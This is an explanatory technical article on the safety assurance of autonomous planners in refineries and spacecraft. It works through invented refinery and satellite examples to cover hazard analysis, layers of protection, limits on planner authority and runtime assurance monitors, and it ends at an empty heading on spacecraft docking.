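# Safety assurance of autonomous planners controlling spacecraft, refineries and other critical infrastructure

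## What a planner controls in a spacecraft or a plant, and how it can fail

An autonomous planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions or set-points to reach goals that people give it. A set-point is the target value for one quantity, such as the temperature at the top of a refinery column or the flow through a pipe. Planners schedule satellite observations, choose operating conditions in refineries and gas plants, and plan routes for planetary rovers. Some search through possible actions or solve an optimisation problem; others use a policy learned from data, or a language model. A planner's mistake can drain a spacecraft's battery so that it stops communicating, or overheat a refinery column, which can then rupture. Safety assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It draws on process engineering, spacecraft operations and software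 verification as much as on AI research.

How much assurance a planner needs depends on the authority it holds. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) treats autonomy as authority that people delegate to a machine and keep within bounds. It adopts a definition of trustworthiness as a system's real competence, given its authority and what its actions could cause. So a planner good enough to suggest tomorrow's schedule to an operator may be far from good enough to carry it out alone.

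Several such systems were in use in 2025 and 2026. NASA's Perseverance rover schedules part of its own day on Mars with an onboard planner, and engineers have used the language model Claude to plan some of its drives. In *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Japanese refiner ENEOS reports that it has an AI system in regular operation on a distillation unit with 24 key operating factors and 930 sensors. The company says the system is a response to the falling number of experienced operators. Aramco uses AI to control part of its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and Honeywell sells an AI product that advises operators in the control room.

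Spacecraft need some of this authority on board because controllers on Earth can't always reach them in time. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, planets block the line of sight, and a landing is over before anyone on Earth can respond. Hobbs and colleagues also argue that satellites closer to Earth need it because their number is growing too fast for operators to give each one its own control room.

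### Two invented examples

A small refinery unit and a small satellite, both invented, are enough to show most of the difficulties with simple arithmetic.

The example unit is a distillation unit. It heats crude oil and separates the vapour by boiling point in a tall column, where cooling has to remove heat so that the vapour condenses. The unit processes 100,000 barrels a day at full rate, and every 1,000 barrels a day brings 0.5 megawatts (MW) of heat that the cooling must take away. Three cooling pumps remove up to 20 MW each. If F is the throughput in thousands of barrels a day and n is the number of working pumps, the cooling keeps up as long as

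0.5 × F ≤ 20 × n.

At full rate, the unit takes in 50 MW of heat, and with three pumps running it can remove 60 MW, a margin of 10 MW. If one pump stops, the cooling capacity falls to 40 MW, and a unit still running at full rate takes in 10 MW more heat than it can remove.

The example orbiter is a satellite that passes over ten targets a day and photographs them. Each picture it stores and transmits is 1 gigabit (Gbit, a billion bits) in high resolution or 0.25 Gbit in low resolution, so a day's pictures total 10 Gbit or 2.5 Gbit. When its memory and radio are working properly, the orbiter stores and sends all ten pictures in high resolution. After a fault in either, it may not be able to.

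### Planning compared with holding a set-point

A basic controller measures only one quantity, compares it with a set-point, and moves a valve or a motor to shrink the difference. It repeats this often, every second or faster in many cases. On the example unit, one such controller holds the temperature at the top of the column by adjusting a valve in the cooling line. If a pump stops, the temperature rises and the controller opens the valve. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can do nothing more, although the temperature is still climbing. Cutting the feed of crude oil would help, but a separate controller continues to hold the feed at its set-point of 100,000 barrels a day.

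A planner can change both set-points because it works from a description of the whole unit. This description, called the planning model, covers the states the equipment can be in, the available actions, the limits and the resources. In classical planning, the oldest form of the problem, the planner receives the initial state, the goals and a set of actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before it and effects that follow it. For the orbiter, "take a high-resolution picture of target 4" might require that the camera is on, the target is in view and at least 1 Gbit of memory is free. Its effects are a new picture and 1 Gbit less free memory. The planner looks for a sequence in which every action's conditions hold when it starts and all the goals hold at the end. If only 0.5 Gbit is free, it can add an earlier action that sends old pictures to the ground and clears them from memory.

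A classical planner guarantees that its plan reaches the goals if the orbiter behaves as the planning model describes, but the real orbiter may not.

NASA makes a similar distinction between automation and autonomy. Hobbs and colleagues cite the agency's definition of automation as controlling a process with a pre-planned set of instructions, and of autonomy as the ability to achieve goals independently of external control. By these definitions, a fixed command sequence that photographs ten targets is automation, while a program that drops target 7 because the battery is low and uses the time for something else has some autonomy.

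### From goals down to hardware

Planners usually move valves or turn satellites indirectly. The organisers of a 2018 workshop at ICAPS, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, described a "planning stack" in which a planner produces a plan of activities, further software refines it and a reactive controller executes it. The stacks below show the two examples, with independent protection added. Times are typical orders of magnitude.

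| Layer | Usual pace | Example unit | Example orbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Minutes to hours | Chooses the feed rate and column temperatures | Chooses targets, times and resolutions |
| Executive | Seconds to minutes | Changes the feed in steps and checks each step | Sends each command on time and checks that the picture is in memory |
| Basic controllers | Seconds or less | Hold flows, levels and temperatures at their set-points | Hold the pointing direction and the temperature of the equipment |
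| Independent protection | Always watching | Cuts the heat and the feed when a limit is crossed | Puts the orbiter into safe mode |

The executive is the software that carries out a plan step by step and reports what happened. Its reports matter as much as its commands. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, point out that a planner needs to distinguish actions the robot attempted from those it completed. They want every report to include a time stamp and to flag any invalid measurement or failed action. Without such a flag, a planner could schedule the orbiter's radio to send a picture that the camera never took.

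The protection system is independent of the rest of the stack, and the planner should have no power over it. In a plant, it is a safety instrumented system, with separate sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. A spacecraft cannot switch off, since it would freeze or lose contact, so its protection system puts it into safe mode, which maintains power, temperature and communication and suspends everything else. Safe mode gives people on the ground time to find the cause, but the spacecraft misses every observation planned for those hours or days.

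Engineers can also have the planning software handle some faults. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes Remote Agent, which NASA tried on its Deep Space 1 probe in 1999. The software diagnosed failures and made a new plan on board when it could not repair them. A planner that can do this may save a day's work that would have been lost in safe mode. But the spacecraft then relies partly on the planner to keep it working, so the planner's errors matter more.

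### Schedulers, optimisers, learned policies and language models

Four kinds of program can do the planning, and they enter the stack at different heights.

A scheduler assigns times and resources to activities that people have defined in advance. It suits the orbiter, where the activities are pictures, turns and radio contacts, and most conflicts concern memory, power or time. A refinery has fewer separate activities and many quantities that vary smoothly, so its engineers tend to use a model-based optimiser. The optimiser uses equations for the equipment to search for the set-points that give the most value within the limits. On the example unit, it would raise F as far as the cooling inequality and the other limits allow, then pass the new set-points down to the basic controllers.

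A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Designers train it on simulations or records of past operation. It often works at a lower level than a scheduler, making the small, frequent adjustments that an operator used to make. A recent variety in robotics, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Wang and colleagues note that even with these models, a faster conventional controller may supply the moment-to-moment feedback.

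Language models are usually used at the top level, where people give instructions in words. Wang and colleagues describe three ways of connecting one to a robot: the model can select a complete skill, write a program or issue small motion commands one after another. The choice affects how quickly the robot reacts. A skill such as "grasp the handle" runs its own fast feedback loop once the model selects it. When the model issues each motion command itself, its response time becomes part of the loop, so a model that takes five seconds to answer is acting on observations at least five seconds old.

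Designers also combine these kinds of planner. A learned model can give an optimiser a starting point, which the optimiser then improves while applying its explicit equations and limits. The robot planner SayCan scores each available skill on its relevance to the instruction and its feasibility in the current situation. Some researchers now ask a language model to write a conventional planner for a whole family of problems, so that engineers can check one program before use instead of checking every answer.

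Safety assurance depends a good deal on where a planner's limits are held. A scheduler or an optimiser tests candidate plans against limits that an engineer can read and correct. A learned policy has only the limits it acquired in training, if any. A language model may reproduce a limit correctly and still propose a plan that breaks it. Both the learned policy and the language model need other software to check their output, and that software needs its own planning model.

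### When no plan reaches every goal

For a long time, researchers tested planners on puzzles, such as getting a monkey to some bananas or taking missionaries and cannibals across a river in one small boat. These puzzles always had a solution, so if the planner returned nothing, there was a mistake in the planner or in the description of the puzzle.

Around 2000, researchers had begun to intend planners for controlling spacecraft, refineries and combat aircraft, according to an abstract published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In those settings, parts break, sensors fail, opponents interfere, and "there may not always be a plan". The proposed remedy is to make trade-offs. An orbiter that cannot get high-resolution pictures should take low-resolution ones. A plant whose temperature rises sharply after a pump failure should reduce throughput, and an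 aircraft that may come under fire should fly as carefully as it can.

The abstract almost certainly belongs to *Planner Feedback: NIL is Not Enough*, a paper in AAAI's 2000 workshop collection *Representational Issues for Real-World Planning Systems*. NIL means "nothing" in the programming language Lisp, so a planner that returns NIL has failed without giving a reason. The paper's authorship is less certain, but its mixture of refineries and aircraft would fit the Honeywell researchers David Musliner and Kurt Krebsbach. Their joint work in Lawrence University's *Publications* includes *A Refinery Immobot for Abnormal Situation Management* (1997). An "immobot" is an immobile robot, in this case a refinery that senses and acts.

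Years earlier, Musliner (1993) addressed the same problem with *CIRCA*, a control architecture that calculates which of its own reactions it can guarantee to finish in time. In one example, a robot packs parts. If the parts arrive too quickly for careful packing, the system calculates this from its own timing and temporarily stacks some of them on a table, which keeps the operation safe but makes the packing less tidy. CIRCA guarantees its safety goals and pursues its task goals only as far as time and computing power allow.

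That division corresponds to two terms that planning engineers use widely. A hard constraint is a limit that no plan may break, even if goals go unmet. A soft goal is worth achieving, but the planner may reduce or drop it. On the example unit, the cooling inequality is a hard constraint and 100,000 barrels a day is a soft goal. When a pump stops, no plan satisfies both. A planner that treats both as mandatory returns NIL. One that distinguishes them can look for the plan that keeps the constraint and reduces output the least, and can report to the operator that the cooling is 10 MW short. Continuing to run with reduced goals is called degraded operation. It depends on the planner having correct information about what has failed, which is often hard to get.

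### Five sources of failure

A plan can fail because of wrong sensor data, broken equipment, a wrong planning model, faulty software in the planner or the executive, or a wrong goal. Several of these can look alike on an operator's screen. A temperature above its planned value may be caused by a drifting thermometer, a failed pump or an error in the planner's equations, and each needs a different fix.

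Wrong sensor data can spoil a plan from the start. Suppose the example unit's feed meter reads 10% low. At a true flow of 100,000 barrels a day it shows 90,000, so the planner raises the feed until the meter shows 100,000. The true flow is now about 111,000 barrels a day and the heat about 55.6 MW. More than half of the cooling margin is gone, but every number on the screen looks normal. Light and temperature cause similar problems in space. Wang and colleagues describe how glare can hide or displace the features that a robot uses to judge its position relative to another spacecraft. They also cite images from MESSENGER, NASA's Mercury probe, showing that its camera's focal length varied with temperature. Engineers can correct for a known drift, but processing cannot recover detail that a saturated image never recorded. The robot then needs a new exposure, another angle or a different kind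 of sensor.

Broken equipment leaves the measurements correct but takes away actions or resources. When one of the three cooling pumps stops, a plan that was sound a minute earlier adds 10 MW of surplus heat for as long as it runs. The planner has to register the failure, remove the pump from its list of resources and produce a new plan before the column reaches its temperature limit. Partial failures are harder to describe than a stopped pump, because a valve that sticks halfway or a memory unit that loses one picture in twenty is unreliable but still partly usable.

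A planner can fail because its planning model is wrong, even when the sensors are accurate and the equipment is sound. Suppose the refinery switches the example unit to a lighter crude oil, which produces more vapour to condense, and the heat to be removed rises from 0.5 to 0.62 MW per 1,000 barrels a day. At full rate the unit now has to remove 62 MW with 60 MW of cooling, but a planner that still uses 0.5 expects 50 MW and detects no problem. Models of machines in space are open to this error because so much of what engineers know about machines comes from the ground. When a robot arm on a free-floating satellite moves, it pushes the satellite the other way, so the same joint command puts the gripper in a different place than it would on the ground. Capturing an object changes the balance again. Wang and colleagues also cite tests on aircraft flights that simulate low gravity, in which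 wheels lost traction and sank deeper into soil than in ground tests with the same load on the wheel. A planner that relied on the ground figures would send a rover up slopes it could not climb.

Software faults can occur in the planner or in the executive. For example, an executive might record a spare pump as running as soon as it has sent the start command. If the pump fails to start, the planner would then count 20 MW of cooling that does not exist. The robot system Inner Monologue uses feedback from a success detector to recover from failed actions, but Wang and colleagues warn that errors in such a detector can mislead the planning. In a spacecraft, radiation can also flip bits in the computer and make a correct program produce a wrong command, which is hardly a concern in refineries. With learned policies and language models, faulty software is harder to distinguish from a wrong planning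 model, because the weights that choose the action also contain whatever the network has learned about the equipment, and an engineer cannot examine the two separately.

Testing a planner against its specification will miss a correct plan for the wrong goal, because the plan meets the specification. Suppose the orbiter's operators set the goal as "photograph all ten targets, using as little data as possible". Ten low-resolution pictures satisfy it with 2.5 Gbit, on a day when the orbiter had room for 10 Gbit, but they are too coarse to show the cracks in an ice sheet that the scientists needed to see. A human operator given the same instruction would probably have asked what the pictures were for. Hobbs and colleagues make this point about the older scales for judging whether a technology is ready for use, which were designed for human controllers, who bring values and context that engineered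 controllers lack. When a planner takes over, somebody has to write that context into its goals and limits.

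## Finding the hazards and deciding what the planner may command

Many of a planner's mistakes are harmless. The scientists lose a picture if the example orbiter's planner skips a target, but they may lose the orbiter if it turns the solar panels away from the Sun for too long. Engineers use hazard analysis to tell such mistakes apart before the system runs. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, or to the loss of the plant or spacecraft. On the example unit, the most important hazard is a column taking in more heat than its pumps can remove. Once engineers know the hazards, they can work out how much protection the unit needs and which commands the planner may give on its own.

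### Deviations, failed parts and unsafe commands

A refinery that adds a planner to an existing unit will normally already have a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) of that unit. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, calls this the most commonly used method of its kind. A team divides the plant into nodes, such as a pipe or a vessel, and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow and temperature to describe deviations from the design. For each deviation, the team suggests causes, follows the consequences and lists the safeguards. On the example unit's cooling line, "less flow" could come from a stopped pump or a half-closed valve. The column then overheats, and the safeguards are the safety instrumented system and a mechanical relief valve that opens by itself when the pressure gets too high.

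Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the components. For each one, engineers list the ways it can fail, the effects of each failure and how anyone would notice it. A cooling pump can stop, run slowly or fail to start. A HAZOP may record all of these as "less flow", but they need different responses. The flow reading shows at once that a pump has stopped, while a pump that cannot restart after maintenance may go unnoticed until the planner raises the feed and relies on it. Engineers can analyse software in the same way, and the guidance to NASA's *HR-39*, a requirement for crewed spacecraft, recommends this for autonomous functions.

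A planner can also create a hazard by giving the wrong command, even when every part works. A HAZOP finds some of these cases, since a wrong set-point is one possible cause of "more flow" in the feed line. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for them command by command. In Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of what each controller commands and which measurements it gets back. Next they look for circumstances that would make each command unsafe, and finally they work out how the controller could come to give such a command.

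The handbook defines an unsafe control action as one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". The context matters because engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. In the handbook's main example, an airliner's automatic brakes must come on after landing and stay off during take-off. Similarly, the command "Set the feed to 100,000 barrels a day" is safe with three pumps running but dangerous with two, because two pumps can cool only 80,000.

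The handbook lists four ways a command can be unsafe, and the example unit's feed-rate command can be unsafe in all four.

| How the command is unsafe | Instance on the example unit | Heat in and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A pump stops at full rate and the planner leaves the feed at 100,000 barrels a day | 50 MW in, 40 MW out |
| The controller gives it | With two pumps running, the planner raises the feed from 80,000 to 90,000 | 45 MW in, 40 MW out |
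| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The planner restores the feed to 100,000 before the repaired third pump is running | 50 MW in, 40 MW out |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | After a pump failure, the planner lowers the feed gradually but stops at 90,000 | 45 MW in, 40 MW out |

Working out the causes then produces requirements for the equipment. For example, a planner might leave the feed unchanged after a pump's shaft breaks because the signal it receives shows only that the motor has power, and the motor is still turning. The planner needs the number of pumps that are moving water, so the unit needs a flow meter at each pump's outlet. Leveson and Thomas derive the need for wheel-speed readings in an aircraft's anti-skid braking the same way, starting from the information the brake controller needs.

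### Sequences that nobody wrote in advance

All three methods work less well when the controller composes new sequences of commands. A HAZOP of a continuous process compares each quantity with its design value, so it covers little about the order of steps. Teams can extend it to written procedures by considering what happens if someone skips each step or does it at the wrong time. Process Improvement Institute's *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2026) estimates that about 20% of the largest chemical, petrochemical and refining companies do this, and that the vast majority of those that should do it do not. The figure is rough because it comes from the institute's own consulting clients.

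A written procedure exists before the shift begins, whereas a planner may produce a new one every morning. The example orbiter can photograph each of its ten targets in high resolution, in low resolution or not at all, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible plans a day, even without considering turns, radio contacts or the battery. A team reviewing one plan a minute, day and night, would need 41 days to review them all.

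An FMEA has a different gap, because it starts from something that has failed, and usually from one failure at a time. An FMEA of the parts would not find the hazard that arises when the orbiter's planner schedules the camera, a heater and the radio together while the satellite is in the Earth's shadow. The three draw more power than the battery can supply for that long, although each is working as its maker intended.

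STPA could find it if the analysts thought of that combination as a context. But they still consider one command at a time, and a planner can string together commands that each look safe. Suppose the rules for the example unit allow the planner to stop a pump for maintenance when the feed is below 80,000 barrels a day, and to raise the feed to 100,000 when three pumps are running. At 78,000, the planner stops a pump. A minute later it raises the feed, because the pump count it receives is two minutes old and still shows three. Each command passed its own test. With or without a planner, STPA can also miss hazards that depend on physical layout, such as a fire spreading from one pump to another nearby, because, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge, a control structure usually omits layout.

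Since nobody can review every sequence of commands, engineers can write each hazard as a condition on the state of the equipment. The inequality 0.5 × F ≤ 20 × n has to hold at every moment, whatever commands came before. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar approach for the planner on EO-1, a NASA Earth-observation satellite. Experts on each subsystem studied the commands that the software could issue and derived from them a list of hazards to the spacecraft. One was that instruments would overheat if they stayed on too long. The limit was 19 minutes for Hyperion and 60 for the Advanced Land Imager. Limits like these apply to any observation plan, including one that nobody has seen. They can't cover a hazard that the experts failed to list, which is a good reason to have several people look for hazards using several methods.

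### Counting the layers of protection

To estimate how often the unit would reach a listed hazard, process engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes how LOPA follows from a HAZOP. The HAZOP team picks out the lines where the safeguards may be too weak. The LOPA analysts then take the frequency of an initiating event, one that would lead to the accident if nothing stopped it. They multiply this frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed and compare the result with a target.

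Suppose that a cooling pump on the example unit fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The safety instrumented system, which should then cut the heat and the feed, fails 1 time in 100. So does the relief valve. The column ruptures only if all three fail together:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year,

or 1 in 100,000. If the refinery's target is also 1 in 100,000 a year, the unit just meets it.

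This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, cite four tests for a valid layer from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. The layer must be designed for the event in question, independent of the other layers, dependable against both random faults and design errors, and possible to test regularly.

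If analysts count a planner that cuts the feed when a pump fails as another layer of protection, the refinery may remove a safety system it still needs. Suppose the planner responded correctly in 99 of 100 simulated failures, so the analysts give it a failure probability of 0.01. The calculated frequency drops to 1 in 10 million a year. The refinery could then remove the safety instrumented system and the calculation would still meet the target, since 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 gives the same answer whether the first 0.01 belongs to the planner or to the safety system. But if the planner receives a wrong pump count and does nothing, only the relief valve is left. Without the credit for the planner, the frequency would be 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000 a year, which is a hundred times the target.

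IEC 61511 guards against this by limiting the credit for ordinary control systems. In a 2025 podcast from the consultancy Kenexis, Ed Marszal, a long-standing contributor to the American committee on these standards, explains that a control system not built to the standard may count for a risk reduction of at most 10, so engineers have to assume that it fails at least 1 time in 10. The example unit's planner sends its set-points through such a system, so the planner's credit could not exceed 10 however well it did in simulation, and it would have to pass the four tests to get even that.

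The standard also lets the control system provide at most one layer of protection in an accident sequence if it caused the initiating event, and at most two if it didn't. A backup controller on standby doesn't count as independent, because it takes over only if something detects the fault in the first controller. Marszal says fault-tree calculations support the limit of two. Two protective functions that share only a processor can together reduce the risk by a factor of 100, but not by 1,000. Two copies of a planner would be less independent than those functions, since both would use the same planning model and, in most designs, the same measurements.

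Analysts should also count the planner among the possible causes of an accident, because it might stop a pump to save electricity or raise the feed too far. Under IEC 61511, they may not assume that an ordinary control system fails less than once per 100,000 hours, or 0.0876 times a year. If the planner causes overheating at that rate, it adds about 0.9 in 100,000 a year to the example unit's figure, nearly doubling it. If analysts count the planner only as a protection layer, their estimate of the risk will fall when it should rise.

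In Kenexis's episode on the clause, Marszal calls that minimum rate very pessimistic for ordinary control loops, which in most plants fail less than once in ten years. But a planner that makes a new plan every hour would meet the rate of 1 failure in 100,000 hours only if no more than one plan in 100,000 were dangerous. Although the standard forbids analysts to assume a lower rate, it gives them no evidence that a particular planner achieves this one.

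Adding up the causes of a hazard can change how much protection a plant needs. Chambers uses the example of an overflowing fuel tank, which led to a vapour cloud explosion at Buncefield in England in 2005. The example has five possible causes, including a level gauge that sticks and an operator who opens the valves to the wrong tank. The worst cause alone requires a further risk reduction by a factor of about 60. All five together require a factor of about 220, which means the tank needs a stricter class of safety system. The figures are illustrative, but Chambers chose them to be typical of studies that companies had sent to the British regulator.

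### When planner and protection share a transmitter

On the same fuel tank, one level gauge both controls the filling and drives a high-level alarm. For most causes of an overflow, Chambers credits the alarm with reducing the risk by a factor of 10. The alarm gets no credit when the gauge itself is the cause, because it would be relying on the same wrong reading. Chambers and Pearson found that some of the companies storing fuel had claimed credit for such an alarm even in that case.

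The example unit has the same problem if its planner and its safety instrumented system share a temperature transmitter. Suppose that the transmitter begins to read too low once in a hundred years. The column appears cool, so the planner stops a pump to save electricity. The real temperature rises, but the safety system gets the same low reading and does not act. Only the relief valve remains:

0.01 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year.

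The middle factor is 1 because the safety system is now certain to fail. Transmitter failure gives a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the figure for pump failure, even though the transmitter fails only a tenth as often as the pump. A second transmitter solves most of the problem, but some of it may remain if both sit in the same pipe and the same deposit can block them.

Some equipment has to rely on instruments alone for protection. Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers* gives the example of a hydrocracker, a refinery reactor in which the reaction can run away and release hydrogen and other flammable gas. When instruments alone must reduce a risk by a factor of 10,000 or more, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires engineers to look again for other kinds of safeguards and for failures that the instruments share. If the instruments must still provide that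 much risk reduction, the engineers have to calculate how the failures depend on one another.

HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warned in a presentation that layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is "not well suited to complex systems", because dependent failures violate its assumption of independence. A planner is likely to create such dependencies because it reads many of a plant's instruments and can move many of its valves. The safest way to use LOPA on a plant with a planner is to count the planner as a possible cause of hazardous events and give it no credit as protection.

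### Setting the limits of authority

Engineers can turn each unsafe command into a limit on what the planner may do. The limits below would suit the example unit. Feed rates are in barrels a day, and the turndown limit is the lowest throughput at which the unit runs stably.

| | Planner alone | With an operator's approval | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed, three pumps running | Turndown limit to 100,000 | | Above 100,000 |
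| Feed, two pumps running | Turndown limit to 72,000 | 72,000 to 80,000 | Above 80,000 |
| Raising the feed | Up to 1,000 every five minutes | | Faster |
| Lowering the feed | Up to 2,000 a minute | Faster | |
| Cooling pumps | Start a pump | Stop a pump | |
| Modes | Normal running, and reduced running after a fault | Return to full rate after a fault | Start-up, shutdown and maintenance |
| Protection system | Read its status | | Change its limits or bypass it |

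The ceiling of 72,000 allows for a feed meter that reads 10% low. When such a meter shows 72,000, the true flow is 80,000, which is the most two pumps can cool. An operator who has compared the meter with a second reading can approve the rest of the range.

The limit on how fast the planner can raise the feed gives an operator a fair chance to notice an error. If the planner counts three pumps when only two are running, and starts to raise the feed from 72,000 barrels a day, it takes 40 minutes to reach 80,000. Applying the same limit to lowering the feed would create a hazard. After a pump failure at full rate, the planner has to cut the feed by 20,000 barrels a day, which would take 100 minutes at the slow rate and takes 10 at the faster rate allowed for cuts. Whether 10 minutes is quick enough depends on how fast the column heats up.

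The planner may work only in modes that the hazard analysis has covered. Under IEC 61511, analysts should consider normal running as well as start-up, shutdown, maintenance and upsets, but many companies' studies cover the last four least thoroughly. A planner trained on records of normal running would also have little information about them.

Operator approval adds less safety than it may seem to. In one study that Chambers and Pearson reviewed, a second operator checked a colleague's tank reading. The analysts assigned each operator an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get 1 in a million. Human-factors specialists objected that people who work together tend to make related mistakes. An operator who approves a feed increase after looking only at the planner's own display may likewise repeat the planner's mistakes, so the approval screen should show readings that the planner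 did not use.

These limits on authority cannot supply a missing command, so they don't prevent the first unsafe command in the STPA table, where the planner fails to cut the feed. Limits that are too tight make the problem worse, for example if the planner had to wait for approval before any cut of more than 5,000 barrels a day. The protection system has to handle a missing command. Software outside the planner also has to enforce the limits, because a planner with the wrong pump count would apply the wrong ceiling.

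### Commands that spacecraft software may not give

A refinery's planner can ask for approval because an operator is always in the control room. According to Cichy and colleagues, a satellite like EO-1 has about eight ten-minute contacts with the ground each day. If they are evenly spaced, a request for approval may wait nearly three hours. Spacecraft engineers therefore have to settle in advance most questions about what the planner may do without approval.

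On EO-1, a piece of software called a bridge helped limit what the planner could command. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes it as the connection between the planning software and the flight software, which operated the spacecraft. The bridge translated a specified set of messages into spacecraft commands. The planner could not issue any command outside that set, although ground controllers could. Cichy and colleagues report that the planner could command the spacecraft only during time windows for which it had clearance. Ground controllers could also tell the bridge to block everything from the planner.

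Within those bounds, the engineers covered each hazard at several levels. To keep the instruments from overheating, operators checked that every command to switch one on had a matching command to switch it off in time. The planner scheduled the two commands together, and both the executive and the flight software switched the instrument off if it stayed on too long. The flight software also rejected dangerous commands from any source, including the ground. Tran and colleagues write that this fault protection "is not foolproof", and that the planner should avoid hazardous situations even where the protection would probably work.

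Four checks that share an origin give less protection than four independent layers in a LOPA. The EO-1 team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's constraints. This kept the two consistent, but it also copied any mistake in the constraints into the checks. In a sample that Cichy and colleagues print, the comment says that an instrument's cover must be open, but the constraint and the check generated from it both require the state "closed". This may be a misprint or an odd name for the state, but if it were a real error, the executive would not have caught it.

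On a crewed spacecraft, giving onboard software too little authority would also be a hazard, because the software may need to issue commands that keep the crew alive. HR-39 requires a crewed spacecraft to be able to run by itself every function whose loss would be catastrophic. NASA requires this because the link to Earth may fail while the crew is absent or incapacitated.

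## Putting independent protection between the planner and the plant

The bridge on EO-1 blocked any command outside a permitted set, but a permitted command can still be dangerous at the wrong moment. Runtime assurance addresses this with a small, verified program that checks every command against the equipment's current state before the command takes effect, and overrides the planner when necessary.

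### Monitor, decision rule and backup

A runtime assurance system repeats four steps:

1. The planner, which engineers have not verified, proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the state of the equipment and predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. A decision rule tests whether the backup controller could still keep the equipment safe from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup's command replaces it.

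Suppose two pumps are running on the example unit and the feed is at 72,000 barrels a day. The planner still counts three pumps and commands a feed of 90,000. The monitor counts the running pumps itself, using the flow meters at the pump outlets, and calculates that the higher feed would produce 45 MW of heat with only 40 MW of cooling available. It rejects the command, and the backup, a short program that can only hold or lower the feed, keeps the unit at 72,000.

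The monitor should run at regular intervals and treat the absence of a new command as a command to keep the current settings. Otherwise it would miss a planner that leaves the feed at 100,000 after a pump has failed.

An independent protection system can also supervise a human controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision-avoidance system then predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

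Much of this work goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but has been proved correct, while the other is fast but too complicated to prove correct. Checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it, so a small checker can accept the fast program's answer if it is right and fall back on the slow program if it is wrong or late.

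Control is harder to check than sorting, because there may be no quick way to tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex therefore tests only whether the backup could recover from the result, so it allows a poor command that leaves room for recovery. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised. Its secondary controller uses the older 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary one can handle.

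For this to work, engineers have to show that a fault in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs in time and works under all the faults the design assumes can occur. On the example unit, running the monitor on its own computer would be sensible, so that a planner that crashes or uses up the memory cannot stop the monitor.

### Allowable states and safe states

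The decision rule depends on the difference between states that are acceptable now and states that the controller can keep acceptable. Engineers call the first group the allowable set. The safe set is the part of it that the system can stay inside indefinitely using its thrusters, brakes or valves.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car driving towards a wall. The car is in the allowable set until it hits the wall, but it is in the safe set only if it can still stop. If it brakes at a m/s² and is d metres away, its speed v has to satisfy

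v² ≤ 2 × a × d.

A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 100 metres only if it is travelling at 40 m/s or less. At 45 m/s and 100 metres from the wall, it will crash even if it brakes immediately, so a monitor that checked only for contact with the wall would act too late.

For the car, engineers can write the safe set as a formula, and a filter that uses such a formula is called explicit. Many systems are too complicated for that, so an implicit filter instead simulates the backup from the predicted state and checks that the simulated path stays within the limits. This takes more computing time during operation, and the check is only as accurate as the simulation. Engineers must separately determine whether the real backup can follow that path before anyone relies on the filter.

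### Correcting a command with a barrier function

Simplex has two settings, the planner's command or the backup's. A control barrier function allows a smaller change. The filter looks for the command closest to the planner's that still satisfies this inequality:

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here x is the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and u is the command. The safety margin h(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The term f(x) is the rate at which the state would change with no command, and g(x)u is what the command adds to that rate. The gradient ∇h(x) describes how much the margin changes with each part of the state, so the whole first term is the rate at which the margin changes. The increasing function α, with α(0) = 0, sets how fast the margin may shrink.

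Far inside the safe set, α(h(x)) is large, so the planner can use up margin quickly. At the boundary it is zero, so the margin is not allowed to shrink. The system therefore slows as it approaches the boundary and, if the model is right, never crosses it.

### A docking spacecraft at 100 metres

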